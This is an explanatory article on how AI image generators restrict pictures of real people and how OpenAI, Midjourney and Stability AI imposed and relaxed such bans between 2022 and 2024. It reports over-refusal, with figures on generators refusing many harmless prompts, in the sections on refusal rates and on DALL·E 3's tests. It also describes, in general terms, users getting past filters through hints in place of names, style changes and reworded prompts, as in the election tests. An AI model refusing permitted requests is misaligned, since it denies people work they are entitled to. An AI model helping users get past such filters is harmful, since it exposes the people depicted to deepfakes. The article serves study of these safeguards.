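# Restrictions on AI image generation of real people and their later relaxation

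## How image generators restrict pictures of people

An AI image generator produces a picture from a written description, an uploaded picture, or both. Most people use one through a company's website or app, and the company decides which requests to fulfil. Since 2022, OpenAI, Google and others have refused whole classes of pictures of people (every realistic face, every politician or, in one case, every human being), then dropped the refusal months or years later. A blanket refusal blocks every request of a kind, whatever its purpose. The narrower checks that usually replace it try to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, with mixed success. How well either approach works depends on how the generator produces a likeness of a particular person.

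### From a prompt to a face

The user's input, called the prompt, steers a process that begins with random noise. Isola's *Generative Models of Images* (2023) explains diffusion, a widely used method. Developers add noise to real images step by step until only noise remains, and they train a model to undo each step. The model can then turn fresh noise into a new picture. A separate component, trained on many pairs of pictures and texts, scores how well an image fits a description, and training pushes the generator towards high scores. The noise determines whatever the prompt leaves open, such as the camera angle. Newer systems build image generation into the chat model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes one that can also transform pictures given as input.

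An image model treats a name in the prompt like any other word, and it links a politician's name to the face if its training data contain enough captioned photographs of that politician. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many are enough in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* They had three versions of Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download, produce 1,000 portraits each of hundreds of celebrities and politicians, using only the names. They then used face-recognition software to compare the portraits with the training photographs and find the number of photographs at which the resemblance jumped. That number was 234 to 369 for politicians and 364 to 527 for celebrities. Politicians may need fewer because they more often appear alone in their photographs. One minor celebrity appeared in 706 training images but alone in only six, and her portraits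 came out poorly. These are old models, and the researchers do not claim that the numbers apply to other models.

Most people don't have many captioned portraits that a generator could have learned from, so prompting with their names produces an invented face. Users can supply a photo instead. According to *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026), current image editors can place a person from a single photo in an entirely new scene, with no extra training on that person. The editor processes the instruction and the photo together and copies details from the photo throughout the generation. A company that wants to restrict images of politicians therefore has to check names and descriptions as well as uploads, while for everyone else it needs to check the uploads.

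### Four restrictions

A ban on realistic faces restricts style. It blocks any face that could pass for a photograph, whether or not the person exists, but allows cartoons and paintings. A ban on uploading real faces restricts input. Users can't alter a photo of a neighbour or of themselves, but they can still generate any face the model can produce from a text prompt. A ban on public figures, meaning widely known people, restricts identity. It still allows pictures of invented people and, unless the company also restricts uploads, of private people.

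A ban on all people is the crudest of these rules and probably the easiest to enforce, because nobody has to identify who is in the picture. One of the filters Google lists for developers covers any person or face and runs only on the finished image. Developers can also choose such a ban themselves, since Google's Vertex AI V1 API has a setting that allows people of all ages, adults only, or no people.

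Applied strictly to four ordinary requests, the rules come out like this:

| Rule | Photo of the president eating ice cream | Cartoon of the president | Photo of an imaginary nurse | Better lighting in the user's own portrait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No realistic faces | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| No uploads of real faces | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| No public figures | Blocked | Blocked, unless the rule covers only photographs | Allowed | Allowed, unless the user is famous |
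| No people at all | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

### What the restrictions are for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), distinguishes harms to particular individuals, such as intimate images made without consent, from harms that spread across society, such as disinformation. A fake photograph of a president collapsing on stage does harm by deceiving voters. A sexual deepfake, a fabricated sexual or nude image of a real person made without consent, injures that person even if no viewer believes it. Defamation requires people to believe that the person did something discreditable. The broadest objection is to any use of a likeness (a recognisable depiction of a particular real person) without permission, even in a flattering picture. Grebe and colleagues add harassment and blackmail, and point out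 that a harmless instruction can become harmful when someone applies it to a particular person.

A ban also prevents legitimate uses. A satirist cannot use the generator to mock a named minister, a newsroom cannot illustrate a story about a court case, and a teacher cannot show a class how a historical speech might have looked. People cannot use it to edit photographs of themselves either. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026), a technical study of image editing, lists creative tools, accessibility and education among the benign uses, then warns about deceptive edits and manipulated identities. The same image can be satire or deception, often depending on its caption or where somebody posts it, and the company does not have that information when it generates the image.

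Companies also block pictures of people because the generator gets them wrong. It may draw nearly every doctor as a white man, or a correction for that bias may go too far. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a step that added varied descriptions of people to users' prompts and inserted a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman into a kingdom of tiny potatoes. Such pictures don't use a real person's likeness, so complaints come from users or from groups the pictures misrepresent, and the company is embarrassed.

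A company can end a ban over faulty output by repairing the model. A ban that protects the people depicted is harder to end. A model that made no mistakes would increase the harm to them, since a flawless forgery deceives and humiliates more effectively than a clumsy one. To lift this ban, the company has to trust its narrower checks or decide to tolerate more of the harm. The two bans may look identical to the user, because both produce a refusal.

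### One request through the safety stack

Suppose a company forbids photorealistic pictures of public figures, and a user types "a photo of the president eating ice cream". The request passes through a safety stack, a series of checks that runs from the chat model's refusal to an inspection of the finished image. Companies differ in the order and number of checks, but the request can be blocked at five points.

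The chat model, which passes the user's request to the image generator, may refuse it. The user then gets a sentence of explanation, whereas a separate filter often returns only an error. Chat models are the most flexible of the checks because they can take the whole conversation into account. They can also refuse harmless requests, such as those that only sound political, and a user with a good pretext can sometimes get a prohibited request past them.

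The next safeguard is a blocklist, a list of forbidden words, in this case the names of public figures. A request for "the president" gets through because it contains no name. OpenAI reports that its testers produced pictures of public figures by using hints in place of names. Name filters also block requests that don't involve public figures. In a post on a Google forum, *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer complained that the company's Imagen 3 model had blocked a close-up of "John Smith", a character with short brown hair and a sharp suit. The name is one of the most common in English, but the error code was the one that Google assigns to prompts that include celebrities. It is unclear whether a word list or something more elaborate produced the block.

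Many systems rewrite a short prompt into a fuller one before the image generator receives it, and this step can also remove a named person. DALL·E 3's rewriting turned "Kim Jong-un" into "a political leader". In a request for a president with an ice cream, the president might become "an older politician in a suit". If the rewriting works, the picture shows a stranger, which is useless for satire and confusing for other users. It may also fail, because the description can still lead the generator to produce the famous face. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, tried rewriting for the opposite purpose, to get harmless prompts past over-strict filters. Refusals fell, but only 66% of the rewritten prompts on sexual themes and 44% of those on illegal activities kept their original meaning.

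An input classifier is a model that sorts a user's text and any uploaded picture into categories such as allowed and not allowed. It can in principle recognise that "photo" and "the president" together describe a forbidden picture, which a list of names cannot do, but its decisions can still depend heavily on wording. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested image editors from Google and OpenAI. OpenAI's system refused one harmful instruction every time but let another through in a third of cases, although a moderation tool had scored the two as equally risky. The researchers suspect that single words, such as "inappropriate", trigger the refusal. Both companies' systems also blocked most edits with harmful wording but fewer than a quarter of neutrally worded edits to unsafe pictures. This is a weakness because the danger is often in the uploaded picture. Even a classifier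 that interprets photographs perfectly cannot tell from a portrait whether it shows the person who uploaded it.

Last, an output classifier checks the finished image. Because it examines the face itself, it can recognize a president whom the prompt never named. It needs some record of what the protected people look like, so it does little to protect someone whose face the company has never stored. It can mistake an invented face for a real one it resembles, and it can miss a real face that is half turned away. It provides no more information about the user's purpose than the earlier checks did.

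Companies combine these checks because each misses things that another catches. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test that used deliberately difficult prompts across many kinds of forbidden content. The prompt check caught 77.2% of violating images, the image check caught 87.3%, and the two together caught 96.1%. Later designs merge some of these checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a single reasoning model that reviews the text, the uploaded pictures and the result after an earlier check has screened the request.

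### Permission and labels

A company that stops refusing all images of real people can let those people decide whether they are depicted. Under an opt-out, the system may depict a person unless they ask the company to stop, which someone who has never heard of the product will not do. Under an opt-in, it needs the person's permission first. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports an opt-out for public figures, while *Editing on the Generative Manifold* recommends both explicit consent before anyone edits a portrait of an identifiable person and opt-outs. Either arrangement still relies on the safety stack to recognise the people who have objected or agreed, which is much easier for well-known people than for private individuals.

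Companies can also add a provenance mark to show that an image came from an AI system. The mark may be metadata attached to the file, as in the industry standard C2PA, or an invisible watermark in the pixels, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID. NIST suggests using both, since a robust watermark is more likely to survive as the picture travels between platforms and metadata can hold more detail, but it considers no such technique a complete solution. A mark doesn't block any images. It may help a viewer who wonders whether a picture of the president is real, but it does very little for the victim of a sexual deepfake. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can also avoid both moderation and watermarks, as Grebe and colleagues note.

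### Unsafe output and over-refusal

Any of these checks can fail in two ways. It can let through a picture that breaks the company's policy (unsafe output), or it can refuse a request that the policy allows (over-refusal). OpenAI (2025) measured both for its GPT-4o image generator and found that adding refusals by the chat model to the other filters reduced unsafe output but increased over-refusal.

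Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern across companies. They wrote thousands of prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, along with harmful counterparts, and tested samples of them on four image models, one of them in two versions. The systems that were better at avoiding harmful pictures also tended to refuse more of the harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 means identical rankings. The average refusal rate for harmless prompts ranged from 2% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 51.7% for DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT.

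On prompts about individuals' private information, the version of DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT refused 88% of the harmless requests and 93% of the harmful ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. The version for developers refused 7.5% of the harmless requests and 55% of the harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suspect the filters are stricter for the general public. If they are right, much over-refusal results from a choice of settings and is little evidence of what the model can do. All of these systems are now old, but newer ones still refuse harmless requests and accept harmful ones. Yang and colleagues found that Google's editor blocked 14% of benign edits and OpenAI's blocked 11.5%. *FVH-Bench* (2026) reports that eleven generators refused, on average, only 2.45% of requests for pictures that are not shocking to look at but would help someone do harm.

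Both errors are measured against the company's own policy, so the figures are easy to misread when the policy changes. Under a ban on public figures, refusing to make even a harmless picture of the president with ice cream is correct. If the company lifts the ban, the same refusal becomes an over-refusal, and a picture that would have counted as an unsafe output is now allowed. A company can therefore have a low rate of over-refusal even if its policy rules out nearly every legitimate picture of a real person.

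## DALL·E 2 in 2022: the ban on realistic faces and its removal in two steps

In April 2022 OpenAI opened its image generator DALL·E 2 to a small group of users and asked them not to share realistic pictures of faces. It dropped the request in June, when it began to block the likenesses of all public figures and uploads of realistic faces. In September it allowed uploads of faces again, but the block on public figures remained past the end of the year.

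### A rule about sharing

Two months before the preview, OpenAI had 23 outside researchers "red team" the model, which means trying to make it fail or break its rules. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), one of their main suggestions was to begin with trusted users only. OpenAI did so, at first limiting DALL·E 2 to non-commercial use by about 400 employees, board members, and hand-picked academics and artists. WIRED reported that spring that some of the red teamers had advised releasing the model without the ability to generate faces at all, because its pictures of people reproduced racial and sexual stereotypes.

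DALL·E 2 could generate realistic faces, but OpenAI did not allow users to publish them. Some press reports later wrongly described this as a block on generating faces. In *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, the pseudonymous early user Swimmer963 complained that photorealistic faces kept appearing in pictures that didn't call for them, which made those pictures unshareable under the terms. Other users worked around the rule by changing the style. In *Creative Explorations with DALL-E 2*, Hertzmann (2022) describes a roboticist's request for pictures of herself with a robot arm pouring coffee. Hertzmann tried various artistic styles, partly because OpenAI disallowed sharing realistic faces and partly because the model was poor at realism in such a crowded scene.

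The software did refuse outright to depict prominent political figures. OpenAI also wrote on its product page, *DALL·E 2* (2022), that it used "advanced techniques" to prevent photorealistic faces of real individuals, but didn't explain them. One of Swimmer963's experiments may show their effect. A request for screenshots from a second season of the television series *Firefly*, which had only one, produced ten pictures with the right lighting and scenery. All ten showed the same leading man, who looked almost like the actor Nathan Fillion but was clearly not him. This is one user's experience with one actor, so it doesn't show how often the techniques worked.

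In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) linked OpenAI's sharing rule to biases the model had inherited from its training data. While the company worked on these biases, it wanted early users to avoid sharing realistic faces and to flag problematic images. On this account, the rule had more to do with faulty output than with harm to the people depicted, although many people assumed it was meant to stop deepfakes of celebrities. The biases were hard to fix. As Vox explains, OpenAI had tried removing sexual content from the training data because such content disproportionately harms women, but the model then produced fewer images of women overall.

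### What the May figures can show

Jang's update of 18 May also contains the only misuse figures that OpenAI published during these changes. Users had made over 3 million images. Less than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations of the content policy, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags. OpenAI deactivated an account for each confirmed violation.

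Multiplying the two percentages gives a confirmed rate of under 0.015%, or fewer than 15 images in every 100,000. This rate covers only images that users downloaded or shared, not those they left in their accounts, and OpenAI did not say how many were downloaded or shared. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) applied the rate to all 3 million images and arrived at about 450. If users downloaded or shared only half of them, the figure would be about 225.

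The bigger problem is that OpenAI measured the rate while the face rule was in force. Users who obeyed it never shared realistic faces, so the shared images included few of the pictures that people worried about most. The users were also unusual, because OpenAI had picked many of them itself and they stood to lose access that few others had. A low rate among them could mean that the rule worked, that they were well behaved, that the detection system missed violations, or that hardly anyone wanted to misuse the model. To find out what would happen without the rule, OpenAI could have lifted it for a random group of users and compared their confirmed violations with everyone else's, but it reported no such trial. Jang wrote that OpenAI believed the rule had been "effective in limiting potential harm", but gave no evidence.

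Even a low violation rate can produce a fair number of violating images. By late September, users were making more than 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). At the May rate of 0.015%, that would be 300 violations a day. This figure is only illustrative, because the May rate may not apply to a much larger and less select public, or to images that users didn't download or share.

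### June: one ban exchanged for two

On 21 June 2022 OpenAI emailed its testers that they could now share photorealistic faces made with DALL·E 2 on social media. A copy of the notice on the company's forum, *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, attributes the change to two new safety measures against "deceptive content". Starting later that day, DALL·E 2 would reject any uploaded image that contained a realistic face. It would also reject attempts to create the likeness of any public figure, including celebrities, and not just prominent politicians as before.

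The press covered this as a relaxation, and for anyone who wanted to publish a portrait of an imaginary person it was one. Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* reports that researchers began posting examples straight away. For other users the rules became stricter. Someone who had been trying out haircuts on a photo of themselves could no longer do it, and a request for a film star, which the old filter let through, now failed. The changes over the year look like this:

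| Request | April to June 2022 | June to September 2022 | From 19 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic portrait of an invented person | Could be made, not shared | Allowed | Allowed |
| Picture of a prominent politician | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Picture of a film star | Not blocked by name, though OpenAI tried to prevent realistic likenesses | Blocked | Blocked |
| Edit of a photo of the user | Could be made, not shared if realistic | Blocked | Allowed |
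| Edit of a photo of a friend | As above, with the friend's consent | Blocked | Allowed with the friend's consent |

The exchange makes sense as a way to protect real people. A generator gets a real face from either a name or an uploaded photo, and each block targeted one of these routes. If both blocks worked perfectly, almost none of DALL·E 2's realistic faces would belong to real people, and there would be much less reason to keep such faces off social media.

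OpenAI did not publish any test of whether they worked. The public-figure block also raised the question of who counts as a public figure, which the old sharing rule had avoided by applying to any realistic face. In a reply on the forum, one user asked about Napoleon, Elvis Presley, King Tut and the Mona Lisa.

Realistic images of invented people can also deceive. The Decoder gave the example of photographs of fictional children in a war zone, which could have a large effect without showing anyone famous. It said OpenAI's content policy would probably forbid such a picture as deceptive. To enforce that policy, a filter or reviewer has to work out the picture's purpose, whereas the old rule kept such pictures off social media whatever their purpose, as long as users complied.

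The reason OpenAI gave for the rule in May also didn't match the reason it gave for lifting it in June. In May it cited bias, but the June measures were about deception, and neither of them changed how the model draws a lawyer or a flight attendant. OpenAI introduced a technique for more diverse pictures of people in July, after users were already free to share faces, so it is hard to argue that the company lifted the ban because it had fixed the bias. Perhaps bias was never the main reason for the rule, or perhaps OpenAI decided that it could tolerate biased pictures in public for a while, but its statements don't show which.

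OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason for the June decision. On 20 July, in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), it announced that it would invite a million people from its waitlist, sell them extra credits at $15 for 115, and let them reprint and sell the images they made. The announcement mentioned children's books, magazine covers and film storyboards. The earlier rule was tolerable in a research preview, but customers with plans like these would have had limited use for images of realistic people that they couldn't show to anyone. This is an inference from the dates, as OpenAI never said that the coming launch influenced its decision. The two narrower blocks were in force when the invitations went out.

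### September: real faces return

The upload block lasted 90 days. On 19 September OpenAI wrote to users that they could again upload and edit pictures of real people. In the letter, which Gizmodo (2022) quotes at length, OpenAI gave users' wishes as the reason. Many people missed using DALL·E 2 to try clothes and hairstyles on themselves and to change the backgrounds of family photos. A reconstructive surgeon had been using it to help patients picture the results of an operation. Film-makers wanted to edit scenes with people in them to speed up their work.

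These are good examples of what people lose under a blanket refusal. The people in the pictures would mostly have been the users themselves, their relatives or their patients, and a new hairstyle seems unlikely to hurt anyone. But OpenAI chose the examples, and it didn't say how many users had asked for the feature or what else people had done with uploads before June. The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* does report that uploads had worked in an earlier version before OpenAI removed them, which fits the claim that users "missed" the feature.

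Allowing uploads weakened the earlier protection. To edit a picture in DALL·E 2, the user marked an area and described what the whole picture should look like, and the model redrew the marked area. Swimmer963 found that it reliably left the rest unchanged. A user could therefore upload a photo of a colleague, mark everything except the face, and have the model draw a new scene around it. Techniques that stop a model from generating a real person's face do little to prevent this, because the face is already in the photo.

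OpenAI relied instead on other safeguards. It said it had made its filters "more robust" at rejecting sexual, political and violent content while reducing false flags, and had built new detection and response techniques to stop misuse. The safeguards now focused on what the user wanted to do with a photo rather than on whether it showed a real face. This let the surgeon and the family photo through. It also left a gap, because many damaging pictures are not sexual, political or violent, such as one of a teacher with a bottle of vodka on the classroom desk or a man on a beach during his sick leave.

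The consent rule filled this gap only in principle. To upload a picture of someone else, users needed that person's permission and the rights to the image. But DALL·E 2 had no way to determine from a photo whether the person in it had agreed, and OpenAI did not describe any step at which that person could confirm or object. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) called it unclear how the company would enforce the rule. Evgen Verzun, a cybersecurity specialist quoted by Verdict (2022), expected it to be difficult to manage and noted that people had also found ways around the previous restriction. The rule did give OpenAI grounds to close an account after a complaint, but by then the picture already existed, and to complain, the victim had to discover it and guess which program had made it.

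The letter said that DALL·E 2 could now support these uses while "minimizing the potential of harm from deepfakes". Press coverage of the letter includes no figures for checking this claim. The most useful would have been the share of abusive edits the new filters missed, the share of harmless edits they refused, and the number of violations since June. OpenAI also didn't explain the new detection techniques. When it removed the waitlist later in September, it announced 1.5 million active users and described the filters in nearly the same words, again without misuse figures. The public evidence for allowing real faces again was therefore weaker than the evidence from May, which at least included a rate.

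A little evidence from outside the company suggests that its filters against sexual content worked well. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, knew of no clear case in which someone had made DALL·E 2 produce particularly offensive material. They had seen Reddit posts by people who tried to get pornography with prompts such as "transparent swimsuit", failed, and often lost their accounts. This evidence is anecdotal, as the three acknowledge, and concerns text prompts, so it doesn't show how the filters handled photos of real people.

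### Stable Diffusion as a rival

Between the two steps, on 22 August 2022, the start-up Stability AI released a competitor, Stable Diffusion, to the public. Willison (2022) points out the crucial difference from DALL·E in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*: the company released the whole model, so anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home. Stable Diffusion also lacked DALL·E 2's filters against public figures, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022).

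Stable Diffusion came with a safety classifier. In its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI said the classifier removed pictures "that may not be desired by the model user" and had settings that the user could readily adjust. This protects users from seeing something unpleasant by accident, but it doesn't protect the people they choose to depict. The licence made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Casper and colleagues add that the classifier didn't work very well and that users could easily disable it.

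People quickly misused the model. It had leaked on the message board 4chan before its official release, and Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) notes that users made nude pictures of celebrities with it. Private individuals were also at risk. Casper and colleagues describe add-on tools that could teach the model a particular person's appearance from three to five pictures.

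OpenAI allowed face uploads four weeks after the release of Stable Diffusion. Verdict connected the two events, noting that competition was increasing and that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, another image generator, had fewer restrictions. The dates and the difference in restrictions are well documented, but it is a guess that OpenAI changed its rule because of them. The passages the press quoted from OpenAI's letter announcing the change mention users, filters and deepfakes, but no competitors.

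The best evidence that competition mattered inside OpenAI dates from the spring, when Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers had been excited to get DALL·E 2 out because they were "seeing that others were catching up". However, Brundage was explaining the original preview, months before Stable Diffusion was released publicly, and he did not mention faces.

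Other facts weaken the case that competition led OpenAI to relax the ban. Stable Diffusion can't explain the June step, because it was released two months later. DALL·E 2 was not visibly losing users in September either. It had more than a million at the end of August and 1.5 million a month later, although it might have grown faster with fewer rules. The nude images of celebrities also gave OpenAI a reason to keep its ban. Caution was part of what it was selling, and PetaPixel described DALL·E as the more brand-friendly choice for that reason. Competition probably made the September decision easier, but users' requests are the only pressure that OpenAI acknowledged.

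Apart from its effect on market share, Stable Diffusion may also have weakened the case for the ban. Once people could make fake pictures of their acquaintances with a free program, a refusal by DALL·E 2 prevented less harm than before, but it hindered the surgeon and the film-makers just as much. It still prevented some harm, since running Stable Diffusion at home took patience and a graphics card with about 7 gigabytes of memory, and many people who would misuse a website won't go to that trouble. OpenAI did not make this argument in its letter. Casper and colleagues would hardly have accepted it as an excuse, because they hold OpenAI partly responsible for Stable Diffusion. They say that by demonstrating DALL·E 2 and publishing many details of its method, OpenAI helped others build a copy without the safeguards in less than five months.

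## The ban on public figures in DALL·E 3 and the 2024 elections

OpenAI's ban on public figures had been in place for 15 months when the company published the system card for its next image generator, DALL·E 3, in October 2023. The rule hardly changed, but OpenAI added several checks to enforce it and kept refusing to generate pictures of public figures through the 2024 US presidential election. Midjourney, a rival with looser rules, blocked pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump during the campaign. There were far fewer deceptive AI images than many people had predicted, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to the blocks.

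### New checks for an old ban

Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of people try an early version in ChatGPT and on the chat platform Discord. OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 of their requests and found public figures in under 2.6% of the results, or about 3,500 images. Some users got a public figure they hadn't named, as even a vague prompt such as "a famous pop-star" could produce a real celebrity.

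OpenAI didn't say how many of the 3,500 images could have deceived or hurt anyone. The card includes a few prompts that OpenAI generated for testing, and they are mild. They include requests for images of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii and the basketball player LeBron James as a jockey.

OpenAI had ChatGPT refuse more requests for images of public figures and added more names to its blocklist. ChatGPT also removed names when it rewrote prompts, so "LeBron James" became "a professional basketball player". An output classifier then checked the finished image for famous faces, since a prompt without a name could still produce a public figure's likeness.

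ChatGPT removed James's name even though the prompt was for a digital painting. The ban therefore also covered images that were clearly not photographs, such as a cartoon of a politician.

### What OpenAI tested

To test the new checks, OpenAI had its language model GPT-4 write 500 prompts asking for public figures and ran them through the whole system. A classifier picked out the images with faces, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images identified the people, and human reviewers checked the results. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version and in none from the launch version.

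The drop from 2.5% to zero is a smaller improvement than it sounds. OpenAI says the early model could draw public figures reliably, so a 2.5% rate suggests that earlier safeguards were stopping or altering nearly all of these requests. If each prompt produced one image, 2.5% of 500 is about a dozen pictures. Zero failures in 500 attempts is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level.

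OpenAI then tried 500 harder prompts from real users in the trial, which it already knew were likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% still produced images of them. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the prompts, and the image system refused another 29.0%. The remaining 36.5% led to images without public figures.

The system did very well at keeping out famous faces, but it also refused 62.8% of the prompts. OpenAI didn't report how many of those prompts asked for something its policy allowed. According to the system card, these prompts asked for public figures less explicitly than the ones GPT-4 had written. A request for an imaginary pop star on a stage, for example, broke no rule, so refusing it would have been a mistake. Another 36.5% of the prompts produced images without a public figure, which probably disappointed some users who had wanted one.

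Neither test measured how many legitimate requests the new checks blocked. OpenAI could have measured this by running permitted prompts, such as requests for invented presidents or crowds at a rally, and counting the refusals. Judging the ban itself would also have required sorting the forbidden requests into harmful and harmless ones.

### Why OpenAI tightened the ban

In the same system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "not seen any evidence of large-scale misuse of DALL·E 2" for misinformation or disinformation over the previous year. Its decision to enforce the ban more strictly therefore looks odd, but there are several possible explanations.

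One possible explanation for the ban is that OpenAI was worried about the next model rather than the last one. It expected some risks to reach a turning point as pictures became more photorealistic. But the measures it linked to this worry were flagging photorealistic images for review, tracing images back to DALL·E 3, and working with the platforms where people share them, not banning public figures. Photorealism is also a poor reason to refuse a painting, such as one of a basketball player on a horse.

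The card also mentions consent and misrepresentation. A celebrity may object to a picture even if it deceives nobody, and evidence about misinformation is irrelevant to that objection.

The lack of misuse was weak evidence for relaxing the rule because, like the misuse figures of May 2022, it dated from when a restriction was in force, and DALL·E 2's pictures were less realistic.

Events outside OpenAI may also have mattered. The company refers to a recent "uptick" in AI images of public figures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group that monitors online platforms, lists some of the best-known fakes of 2023. Pictures of Trump trying to evade arrest spread quickly in March, and in May a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon caused a brief dip in the stock market. Of these, a ban on public figures would have stopped only the pictures of Trump.

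The simplest explanation is that OpenAI already had a rule and the trial showed that the new model was producing images that broke it, sometimes when users hadn't asked for them. OpenAI could fix this without reassessing how harmful such pictures are. As a result, it entered an election year with a stricter ban and no published estimate of what the ban prevented or of its drawbacks.

### Candidates and ballot boxes

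In January 2024, OpenAI (2024) said in its plans for that year's elections that DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. A month later, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested four image generators with 40 prompts about the US election. Half the prompts asked for images of Biden or Trump in compromising situations, such as in a jail cell, and the other half asked for scenes of electoral fraud or intimidation with no famous person, such as ballots in a dumpster.

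The researchers first tried each prompt as written. They then made up to five attempts with altered wording and kept the best image. They counted a failure if at least two of three assessors found the result realistic and potentially misleading. These were the failure rates:

| Tool | Candidates | Voting scenes | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 0% | 75% | 38% |
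| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus (with DALL·E 3) | 0% | 55% | 28% |

The group doesn't give DreamStudio's rate for candidates, but it can be calculated from the other two figures. The failure rate across all four tools was 41%.

OpenAI's ban worked well in this test. The researchers failed to get any misleading pictures of either candidate out of ChatGPT, even with altered prompts. With only 20 prompts, the true failure rate could have been as high as 14%, but a later test by the same group also found it to be low. The ban didn't cover the voting scenes, because a picture of stolen ballots doesn't need to show a public figure. OpenAI's policy did prohibit content that might influence the political process, with ballot boxes as an example, but its filters enforced this much less reliably than the ban on public figures. Its red teamers had warned of the problem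 before the launch, when they produced realistic pictures of political events that never happened.

The rates describe what a determined person could do. ChatGPT produced no realistic images from the prompts as written, so all of its failures came from altered prompts. A low rate doesn't always mean that a tool has good safeguards. DreamStudio rarely refused anything, but many of its images had such obvious errors that the assessors didn't find them convincing.

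### Midjourney's temporary block

Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, said in February that the company was close to banning pictures of Biden and Trump for the next 12 months, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney 'Close' to Banning Trump, Biden Images for the Next Year* (2024). He was already considering a block when the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its results in March, though the report may have led him to act sooner.

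On 13 March Holz told users that it was time to "put some foots down on election-related stuff for a bit". O'Brien (2024) reports in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* that the Associated Press tested Midjourney that day. A request for an image of Biden and Trump shaking hands at the beach led to a warning about a banned prompt, and a second attempt triggered an "abuse alert". Less than a week earlier, a user had been able to generate an image of Biden eating ice cream.

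Holz's reasons were mostly practical. He said he didn't care much about political speech and didn't want to spend all his time policing it. Midjourney's website listed 11 employees, while its Discord group had more than 19 million members. Blocking two names takes much less work than telling satire from deception, which requires people or good classifiers. Holz didn't expect the block to stop serious forgers, who he thought would use tools they could train on a particular person.

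Midjourney's block on images of Biden and Trump turned out to be weak. In June the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested Midjourney and ChatGPT again, this time with prompts about Biden, Trump and four European leaders. The group's *AI election misinformation* (2024) reports that Midjourney produced misleading images in 50% of the tests on Biden and Trump, in some cases after trivial changes to a prompt it had refused. Its failure rate across all six leaders was 40%, so the rate must have been lower for the four Europeans, whom it had never promised to block, perhaps because it drew them less convincingly. ChatGPT failed in 3.3% of the tests.

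Holz described the block as temporary but didn't explain exactly what had changed. It is unclear when Midjourney lifted it, or whether it did.

### A quarter of a million refusals

Three days after the election, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests under the ban in the month before the vote, or over 8,000 a day. The requests were for DALL·E images of Trump, Biden, Kamala Harris, JD Vance and Tim Walz.

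The 250,000 refusals show that many users wanted pictures of the candidates and that the filter was active, but not that OpenAI prevented 250,000 deepfakes. Some requests may have been for deceptive photographs and others for birthday cards, caricatures or school project illustrations, but OpenAI gave no breakdown. A user who rephrased a prompt five times after a refusal may have added six to the total. The figure also doesn't include the forbidden pictures that got through, or the people who gave up on ChatGPT and used another program.

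Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) give a better picture of the filters in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*. They turned 200 news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts for photographs. From August to the end of November, they sent the same prompts every week to the developer versions of three image generators.

OpenAI's system blocked 17% of the requests. It rewrote the rest, and only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name, mostly because the system had treated "Vance" as a first name. A request for a photograph of Tim Walz on the campaign trail, for example, became a request for one of "a Caucasian male politician". The system thus removed politicians' names far more often than it refused requests. OpenAI's figure of 250,000 counts only rejections, so if ChatGPT behaved similarly,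 many more requests than that may have ended without a picture of the candidate.

OpenAI's system refused prompts inconsistently. When it blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked a close paraphrase only 25% of the time. Most prompts that it blocked at least once got through in more than half of the weeks. One prompt that it blocked every time described Harris staging a coup against Biden, based on a headline from the conservative outlet Newsmax.

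Stability AI's filter let through almost everything until two weeks before the election, when it began to block about 64% of the prompts, including 96% of those about people on the presidential tickets. Two weeks after the election, it returned to its earlier behavior. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's policy that would explain this. Stability AI seems to have introduced and lifted an election block within a month without announcing it. The third company, StarryAI, blocked nothing.

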